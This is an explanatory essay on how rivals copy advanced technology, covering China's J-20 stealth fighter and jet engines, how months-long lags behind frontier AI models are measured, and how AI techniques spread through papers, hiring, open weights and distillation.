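A radar sends out radio waves and detects the ones that an object reflects back. Designers make an aircraft stealthy by shaping it to reflect most of the waves in other directions and coating it with materials that absorb some of the rest. Much of the theory was public. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated, and in the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the American company Lockheed, used it in a computer program that predicted how visible an aircraft made of flat panels would be on radar. Lockheed then built the F-117, a stealth attack aircraft that entered service in 1983. The Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft, although it had the theory first.

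The theory was a small part of what Lockheed needed. Its engineers called the early design the "Hopeless Diamond" because its shape was so bad for flying, and Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, believed it would never fly. Gilli and Gilli point out that he would have been right without computers to adjust the controls constantly. The software came out of more than 20 years of work by dozens of people. The aircraft also had to be built with extraordinary care. Three slightly loose screws, with heads sticking out less than an eighth of an inch, were enough to make it visible to radar. A photograph of an F-117 shows its shape but does not reveal the software or the precision needed to build it.

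The next big step was the F-22, which entered service in 2005. It is a stealth fighter that can also cruise faster than sound without afterburners, which add thrust but burn a lot of fuel. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, followed in 2017, 12 years after the F-22 and 34 years after the F-117. China's programme began only in the late 1990s, so it was not trying to build a stealth fighter for much of those 34 years.

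China had several chances to study American stealth technology. In March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117, and according to Gilli and Gilli, China obtained the wreckage. They also report that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. In *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* (CSIS, 2011), James Lewis mentions an earlier intrusion at a military research centre at China Lake, California, in which hackers allegedly took files on stealth. Lewis also describes how Chinese staff learned from an American airliner plant in Shanghai in the early 1990s. They photographed and measured the machinery when the plant was empty, and picked up advanced practices by working there.

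It is still unclear how much any of this helped. China denied having received parts of the F-117. Lewis did not believe the denial, but he concluded that there was not enough information to tell whether the J-20 used American technology. He was suspicious partly because experts had not expected China to develop such an advanced aircraft so soon. As with the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb, though, the experts may simply have underestimated the programme. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, so its designers must have settled its basic shape well before the last of the intrusions, which limits how much the thefts could have helped.

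### Why fighter engines are hard to copy

The J-20 entered service without the engine its designers had intended for it. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor. In a modern fighter engine, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal of a special alloy, with fine passages inside that carry cooling air. According to Gilli and Gilli, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a spinning part can affect how the whole system works.

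An engineer who buys such an engine and takes it apart can measure a blade and analyse its metal, but cannot tell from the blade how fast the manufacturer cooled the mould or how many bad castings came before a good one. Stolen documents may not help either. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explained that stolen designs may be out of date, may leave out the production steps for certain materials, and may contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. He also listed small, easily missed faults that can cause a disaster, such as impurities in a cast blade or cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter.

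Testing takes a long time because some faults appear only after an engine has run for hundreds of hours. After changing a part to fix a fault, engineers have to run the engine again to see whether the change worked and whether it caused a new problem. More money can buy more test engines, but each one still has to run for just as long.

Only the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China have produced engines for combat jets, according to EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 “Fat-Neck” Closes Gap with F-35* (2026). China has been working on the type used in modern fighters since the 1980s. Its first successful engine of this type, the WS-10, was unreliable for years. In 2004 China broke off an agreement to build Russian Su-27 fighters under licence and began producing its own version. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that the Chinese engines in this version at one point needed an overhaul every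 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27. Between 2010 and 2015 China spent about $22 billion developing engines for its combat aircraft.

China also tried to buy a newer engine, Russia's 117S. In 2010 it asked for a large number of them, but Russia would supply the engine only inside a complete fighter, the Su-35. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that in November 2015 China agreed to buy 24 Su-35s for more than $2 billion. China therefore obtained working examples of an advanced foreign engine, as the Soviet Union had with the Nene, but it did not quickly produce a copy.

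The first J-20s flew with older Russian engines. The WS-15, the engine designed for the J-20, exploded during a ground test in 2015, and an anonymous source said in 2018 that engineers had still not found the main cause of its problems. That November, three of the four J-20s that flew at the Zhuhai air show, where China displays its newest aircraft, had Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli took this as a sign that even the interim Chinese engine was not very reliable.

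### Complexity and absorptive capacity

In an article in International Security, Gilli and Gilli try to explain why copying had worked for the rising powers of the early twentieth century but was going so badly for China. They start from the premise that imitation is cheaper and faster than invention only if the imitator can acquire the necessary industry and skills without much trouble and the inventor's know-how spreads fairly easily. They argue that weapons have become so complex that neither condition holds any longer.

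The laboratories, factories, staff and experience a country needs to make use of someone else's knowledge are its absorptive capacity. In the 1930s a country needed relatively little of it to copy a combat aircraft, which had hundreds of components. By the 1950s an aircraft had tens of thousands, and by the 2010s about 300,000. The growth in software has been even steeper:

| Aircraft | Year | Lines of code |
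| --- | --- | --- |
| F-4 Phantom II | 1958 | 1,000 |
| F-22 | 2006 | 1.7 million |
| F-35 | 2015 | 5.6 million |

Building an aircraft is harder than the number of parts suggests because parts can interfere with one another. An aircraft with 300 components has about 45,000 possible pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Mauro Gilli gave Gady the example of a perfectly made component that corrodes because of the metal in the part next to it. A country that copies an American component and installs it in an aircraft of its own design may have similar problems that the Americans never had.

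The skills and equipment needed to copy a weapon have also become more specialised. During the First World War, car makers could move into building aircraft with the tools and skills they already had. Rolls-Royce delivered a very good aircraft engine within a year of starting to make them. Since 1945, according to Gilli and Gilli, makers of military aircraft engines have used machine tools more precise than any commercial company has or needs. A country with a strong car or electronics industry therefore cannot simply switch its factories to making fighters.

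The Soviet navy ran into this problem with submarine propellers. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how to make the propellers that the United States had developed to make its submarines much quieter. But the information was useless without computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could build. It didn't have to learn to build them, because in the early 1980s it bought them from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with control equipment from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western export controls.

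Experience is harder to acquire than machinery. As with bomb design, much of what aircraft makers know is tacit, and Gilli and Gilli argue that it has also become organisational, spread across so many people that no one person could pass it all on. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A single inventor in 1900 might have understood an entire machine well enough to rebuild it elsewhere, but an engineer who defected from the F-35 project would take only a small fraction of the project's knowledge.

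Computers have not removed the need for this experience. When the American F/A-18 fighter developed a problem in flight that computer models had failed to predict, the models were little help in solving it, so the manufacturer had to rely on extensive testing. Andrea Gilli told Gady that 3D printing might make some components easier to reproduce, because it turns manufacturing details into written instructions for a standard machine. But a printer cannot make a whole engine or radar, and the parts it makes best are not the most difficult ones.

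### The *Dreadnought* and the F-22

To test their theory, Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought* with China's response to the F-22. *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy commissioned in 1906, was faster than older battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had been building its own warships in significant numbers for little more than a decade. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, also obstructed research on turbines and resisted larger guns because he feared that expensive ships would lose him political support. German yards knew about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship from 1903 but kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905.

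Germany still caught up in three to five years. By 1910 or 1911, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Krupp, the country's largest steel and arms company, made six-inch armour that protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate. By the count Gilli and Gilli use, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

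They argue that China should have found its task easier than Germany did. China's economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 percent between 1890 and 1916. China also had far more foreign investment and stolen information. Yet after about 20 years of work, its fighter was still inferior to the F-22. Radar could detect some of its features from the side and rear, and small extra wings near the nose made it easier to detect from the front. It also had weak engines and problems with its flight-control software.

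The growth figures make the comparison weaker support for their argument than it seems. An economy can grow more than thirtyfold in a generation only if it starts out poor. In 1906, Germany already made more steel than Britain and had an outstanding chemical industry, which helped it improve its shells. In the 1990s, the only combat aircraft China could build were based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference between the two cases must come from the countries' starting points, and the comparison cannot separate this from the effect of more complex weapons.

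Japan's experience is more convincing because Japan was rich and technically advanced. In the 1980s and 1990s, after decades of working with the United States on weapons, it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. Gilli and Gilli cite the political scientist Stephen Brooks, who judged the F-2 no better than the F-16C and at least twice as expensive. The Soviet copies of the 1940s support the same conclusion, because the Soviet Union copied a bomber in two years despite being poor and badly damaged by war.

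Another of their examples is the F-22, which the United States stopped producing in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, equal to a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 more aircraft. This shows how quickly a country can lose the means of producing an aircraft, even one it invented. It is weaker evidence about lost know-how, since much of the cost of reopening a production line is for tools, factories and suppliers.

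Gilli and Gilli also argue that imitation saved China little money or time. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, citing estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 percent. The price per aircraft is also a poor measure of what China saved, because copying a design mainly reduces research and development costs.

The comparison of development times has a similar weakness. Both fighters took about 20 years from the start of the project to entry into service, but the Americans started with long experience of building advanced fighters and China did not. The equal times therefore don't show that copying failed to speed China up. As with the Soviet bomb, an imitator that only keeps pace with a much better-equipped leader may still have gained a good deal from what it copied.

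### Objections from other scholars

Mauro Gilli told Gady that the most common objection to his argument was that a state that wants a weapon badly enough will find a way to build it. He replied that some production techniques take long experience to master, however much a government wants them, and that China's most advanced engines were still exploding after decades of work and more than $20 billion. His argument is persuasive about how long copying takes, but it does not show that a government with enough money and patience will fail. Gilli and Gilli say explicitly that China is not destined to fail.

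*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) debated Gilli and Gilli's article in a later issue of International Security. Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars the article had criticised, had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that as armies use more commercial technology, their weapons could become easier for others to "loot". Gilli and Gilli had answered in the article that militaries may be able to buy the components commercially, but still have to make them work together in a machine that flies at twice the speed of sound. This is a good answer for fighters, but a weaker one for weapons that consist mainly of commercial parts or software, which need less specialised integration.

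Robert Farley, a specialist in military affairs, took the theory seriously in *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019). He wrote that if it was right, a leader in military technology might now keep its advantage longer than in the past, contrary to what most analysts expected. But he objected that China was second only to the United States in stealth.

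Gilli and Gilli answered him in *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat. They were struck by how little stealth had spread, given that Ufimtsev's work had been public since 1962 and American engineering professors had been publishing on stealth since the 1980s. They also argued that second-best stealth technology may be worth little. A stealth aircraft has to hide from radars that keep improving, so a small defect can cancel most of the benefit. A country with inferior stealth might compensate with electronic warfare or by forcing fights at close range, but they thought China had instead tried to beat the United States at its own kind of air combat.

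Farley's point is more damaging than this reply suggests. China overtook Russia, even though Russia had been designing first-rate fighters and engines for decades and had examined the same F-117 wreckage. If long experience mattered most, Russia should have been ahead. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, predicted in *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* (2020) that China would become the leading source of non-Western combat aircraft from the mid-2020s. He also raised the possibility of technology flowing from China to Russia. A country with enough money and industry can evidently build absorptive capacity fast enough to pass a more experienced rival.

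### Chinese fighters in 2025 and 2026

China has replaced the Russian engines in its new J-20s with its own. *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet* (Yeo, 2021) reported that J-20s with Chinese engines appeared at the Zhuhai air show in September 2021. Less than three years earlier, most of the J-20s there had Russian engines. The Chinese engines were versions of the WS-10, which had once needed frequent overhauls.

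The WS-15 has been slower to arrive. An official of China's state engine company declared it ready for mass production in March 2023, according to Kadidal and Narayanan in *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*. A J-20 did not fly with two of them until three months later, on 29 June, according to The Diplomat's *China’s J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023). In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of what looked like a newly built J-20A, the upgraded version, with WS-15s. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) cites as evidence the shape of the exhausts and the yellow primer that the factory normally applies before delivering an aircraft.

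But when J-20As flew at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026, they still had WS-10 engines. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, says it is unclear how many aircraft have the WS-15. He suggests the newer engine may still have problems, or the Chinese air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. The best WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, and the target for the WS-15 is 40,000. The F-22 has had its intended engine since 2005. If the WS-15 is not yet in regular service, the lag in engines is at least 21 years and growing, compared with 12 years for the aircraft.

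The thrust that Chinese state television has claimed for the WS-15 is higher than that of the F-22's engine. 19FortyFive warns that peak thrust is the easiest figure to announce and one of the least meaningful. An engine's value also depends on how long it lasts, how much fuel it burns and how often it breaks down, and China publishes little about these. State media are no more reliable on the aircraft as a whole. In *China's state media gives key details* (Li 2026), one commentator credits the Chinese engines shown in 2021 with sustained supersonic cruising, but Newdick describes that as a capability the WS-15 is meant to provide.

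The growth of the fleet is much clearer. RUSI estimated that China had about 300 J-20s in mid-2025 and was building about 120 a year, according to Particle.news' *RUSI Projects China Could Field About 1,000 J-20 Stealth Fighters by 2030*. That rate would give about 480 by the end of 2026, close to the roughly 500 estimated in Balestrieri (2026), *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*. The United States has hundreds of F-35s as well as its F-22s, but RUSI found that China is building J-20As at more than double the rate at which the United States is buying F-35s, according to NZCity. China has also launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, by catapult from an aircraft carrier. Only the United States had done this with a stealth fighter before.

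*The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats* (Bronk, 2026) concludes that by 2025 Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance than it had in 2020. Nobody outside the two air forces can say how a J-20 would do against an F-22. The J-20 has never fought, analysts still have doubts about its software, sensors and engines, and Balestrieri considers Chinese pilots less capable than American ones.

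Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not easily copy America's advanced weapons or erode its military-technological superiority "any time soon". They were right that copying would be hard. Despite all it had stolen and bought, China needed about two decades to put a stealth fighter into service, and it has taken even longer to develop the engine. Their prediction about American superiority has proved much less accurate. Seven years after the article appeared, China was mass-producing stealth fighters with its own engines, and it could threaten American control of the air without matching every part of the F-22. The United States had also made it easier for China to catch up in numbers by ending F-22 production in 2011, six years before the J-20 entered service.

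## How far rivals lag behind the AI frontier

China may still be more than 20 years behind the United States in fighter engines, but the developers of the best AI models stay ahead for only months. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the most capable open-weight models were on average four months behind the most capable closed ones. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Other measurements give six, seven or eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap.

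### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing many models, such as contest maths problems or bugs to fix in real software. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models fail almost everything on a hard one and later models pass almost everything on an easy one. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, which also makes them difficult to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if nobody tested it on the easy ones.

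The approach comes from the statistics of school exams, where it goes by the name of item response theory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a US government body, uses a simple version for its own measurements. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals a task's difficulty, and about 73 percent of the time when its capability is one unit higher. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. Epoch's version uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

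The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. To estimate how uncertain the scores are, Epoch repeatedly draws random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates the whole index from each one.

### Counting the months for one model

On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6. To find its lag, one looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

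| Model | Release date | ECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

GPT-5 Pro fell just short, and Gemini 3 Pro passed the mark on 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Epoch AI had revised both scores slightly by September, but the lag is still five months.

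That is the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. None had appeared by 28 May, when Epoch's study ended, by which time the lag was more than six months. Epoch therefore averages the lag over every day of the period.

The answer also depends on whose result one starts from. On the September scores, the first Chinese model to beat OpenAI's o3 was Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. But the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.5's score was GPT-5, and counting from its release gives a lag of less than six months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the usual measure the backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the rival will need to reach today's frontier,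 a forecast that depends on things benchmarks don't measure, such as how many chips the rival has.

### Why the gap can be four, six or seven months

Epoch's four-month average is based on a lenient test. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the random samples, so an open model can pass even when the closed model is probably better. If Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

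A third method converts the difference in points into time. Over the same period, the best open model was on average 8 points below the best closed one. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap is about seven months, and Epoch's range of 7 to 11 points is six to nine months.

The gap measured this way grows as soon as the leader improves. At its release, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The backward-looking count stayed at five months because it depends on when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

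In early 2026, a rival probably took six or seven months to match a result, though a leader stayed clearly ahead for closer to four. The small rise since October 2025 may not mean much, because the earlier estimate covered nearly three years.

The lag then seems to have shortened. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3, which closed models had first passed on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. That is a lag of just over four months, with no allowance made in Kimi K3's favour. The points method also gives a little over four months, as Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. However, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

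### Chinese models and the choice of tests

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, so their lag is much the same as the open-weight lag, but measured over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It measured the lag for each day, as it did for open-weight models, but treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The frontier was then rising by only about 6 points a year, so a given difference in points took longer to make up.

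CAISI found a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. On CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results suggested that the model matched models only two months old.

The two sets of results come from different tests. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included two that are not public. On one of the private ones, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models it supposedly matched, scored 60 percent. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on three public maths contests, but both scored above 90 percent, so those contests cannot show much of a lag between leading models.

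Developers can also tune a model to public benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private tests. For V4 Pro, though, DeepSeek's choice of which benchmarks to report probably made more difference than tuning. Epoch's index relies on benchmarks with public results, and the model's September score of 149.2 implies a lag of more than eight months.

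An eight-month lag can mean a large gap in ability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

### Cyber skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mainly compares closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where they have to plan and carry out a long attack by themselves. GLM-5.2 got as far on these as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four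 to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models from most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 had not done so by July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes did not estimate how many months this gap represented.

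These results bear on a disagreement about how fast the American lead is shrinking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released ten weeks later, rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But Amodei was talking about cyber skills, where Kimi K3 was still well behind. The latest estimate also falls within his range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model on cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

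### How DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and showed that performance improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the training details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position.

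DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview and 142.7 for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as the full o1 on reasoning tasks, which would make the lag five weeks. But on Epoch's broader index, no Chinese model passed the full o1 until July 2025, seven months after its release.

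DeepSeek published far more than OpenAI had. Anyone could download R1's weights, and a paper described how DeepSeek had trained it. The company started with a model it already had and set it maths and programming problems whose answers software could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. An experimental version trained only in this way learned to write longer chains of reasoning and go back over its mistakes, though the text was often hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then added further rounds of training. The paper also described two approaches that had failed. DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full training code, but competitors could now start from a method that worked.

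OpenAI's secrecy therefore kept a working recipe from rivals for four months at most, and possibly less, since Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, 11 weeks after o1-preview. Both Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, knew from o1 that the approach worked and roughly what it was, which is more than Soviet physicists learned from the Bravo explosion. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes DeepSeek as extremely quick to change direction, faster than many American companies.

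One case cannot show how long such secrets usually last. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which one company pulls ahead with an advance and the others then work out what it did and catch up. If so, an average over several years understates the lead just after an advance and overstates it later.

### Unreleased models and unknown methods

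All these lags are measured from release dates, so they leave out any time the leader held its model back. OpenAI announced o3 and its test results on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. That wait of nearly four months was as long as Epoch's average lag for early 2026. Kimi K2.5 beat o3's score nine months after the release and 13 months after the announcement, although the released version differed from the announced one. Companies do not announce most unreleased models, so outsiders cannot correct for these delays. Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates may be too low.

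A rival can match the leader's score without having learned the leader's method, since it may have relied on distillation. According to Interconnects, distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, but benchmark results alone are not enough to confirm this. R1 is an unusually clear case because DeepSeek published its recipe, which shows that it had a working method of its own. People outside the two companies still don't know whether that method was the same as the one OpenAI used for o1, because OpenAI has never published it.

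## How AI techniques reach rival developers

AI developers learn from one another in many ways, most of them legal. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and download each other's open-weight models. Some also train on the answers of a competitor's closed model, often against the competitor's terms of use, and a few people have copied confidential files. Ideas can spread by almost any of these routes, but detailed recipes, finished models and practical skills can each spread by only some of them.

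### Published research

Every competitor can read a published paper on the day it appears. They learn the idea and, if the paper is detailed, much of how to implement it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses an attention method that builds on published work. Attention is how a language model weighs the earlier words of a text when predicting the next one, and the standard version needs more computation as the text grows longer. SemiAnalysis traces Moonshot's version through three earlier methods: linear attention, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Linear attention removed one operation from the standard formula so that the computer could do the others in a more efficient order.

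Papers have become less informative about the newest models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, observed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. He predicted that American developers would get years ahead if they protected their secrets, but he expected the secrets to leak first because of poor security. The lead has remained a matter of months, which fits his warning about leaks but fits equally well with rivals working out the techniques themselves.

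Competent outsiders can sometimes work out a technique from very little information. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Even a rival that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a new model with it, plus time for any experiments to get the method working.

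### Staff who change employers

People who move to a competitor take skill with them as well as ideas. They remember which experiments failed, and they have what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies cannot easily transfer taste, but a company can hire someone who has it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now makes some of the world's most capable models.

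A new hire can pass on an idea in one conversation, but colleagues may need months of working with them to pick up a skill. Aschenbrenner thought a lot also leaked through gossip at San Francisco parties, but he did not think leaks were inevitable. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and some trading firms keep their edge even though an hour's conversation could destroy it.

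Staff who change employers probably do more to narrow the gaps between American companies than to help Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Departing employees may take their skill but not their employer's files, and companies sue one another over suspected theft of trade secrets. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded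 guilty to stealing one trade secret and received an 18-month sentence in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied.

### Open-weight releases

Competitors can download an open-weight model as soon as it is released and use it to generate training data, but they get the training method only if the developer publishes that too, as DeepSeek largely did with R1.

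This route also runs from China to the United States. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal because Moonshot had released the model's weights.

### Why answers reveal behaviour but not method

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to predict the answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that distillation originally meant only training a weaker model (the student) to match the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) gave to every possible next word. Public services do not reveal enough of these probabilities, so rivals train on the text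 of the answers instead.

A developer can train its own model, the student, on answers from a rival's model, the teacher. Training on enough answers adjusts the student's weights until it answers similar questions in a similar way. But the answers show little about how the teacher was trained. A correct proof looks much the same whether the teacher learned from textbooks, from paid mathematicians or by trial and error, and the proofs don't include the experiments the rival abandoned.

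Training a model on worked solutions improves it more than training it on bare answers, at least for easy problems. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model initially solved less than 1 percent of a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and answers raised this to 3 percent, and training on step-by-step solutions from commercial models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On a harder set, the model reached 11 percent with bare answers and only 12 to 16 percent with full solutions. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder but does not prevent it.

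Students also keep less of the teacher's ability as they get smaller. Epoch AI compares R1 with smaller models that learned from its answers. MATH and AIME are sets of maths problems, AIME being the harder, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Weights in use (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
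| Large student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student got less than half of R1's score on two of the three tests, but someone who tested it only on MATH, the third, would conclude that it had learned most of what R1 could do.

Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts at a problem, and the rival has to pay for the computing to generate those attempts. The rival can still use the teacher model to set problems or mark answers. Lambert thinks Chinese developers already have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, judging by their published research.

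Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in September 2026 that because Chinese companies distil American models, they "can never get ahead of us". Lambert had already given a counterexample involving two Anthropic models. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to careful distillation from versions of Opus. A distilled model can overtake the original if its developer adds other improvements or if the original's developer is slow to release the next model.

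### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers. It linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, technical records and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also said that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

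Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. He estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than the 20 billion in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3. But he cautioned that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and that working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

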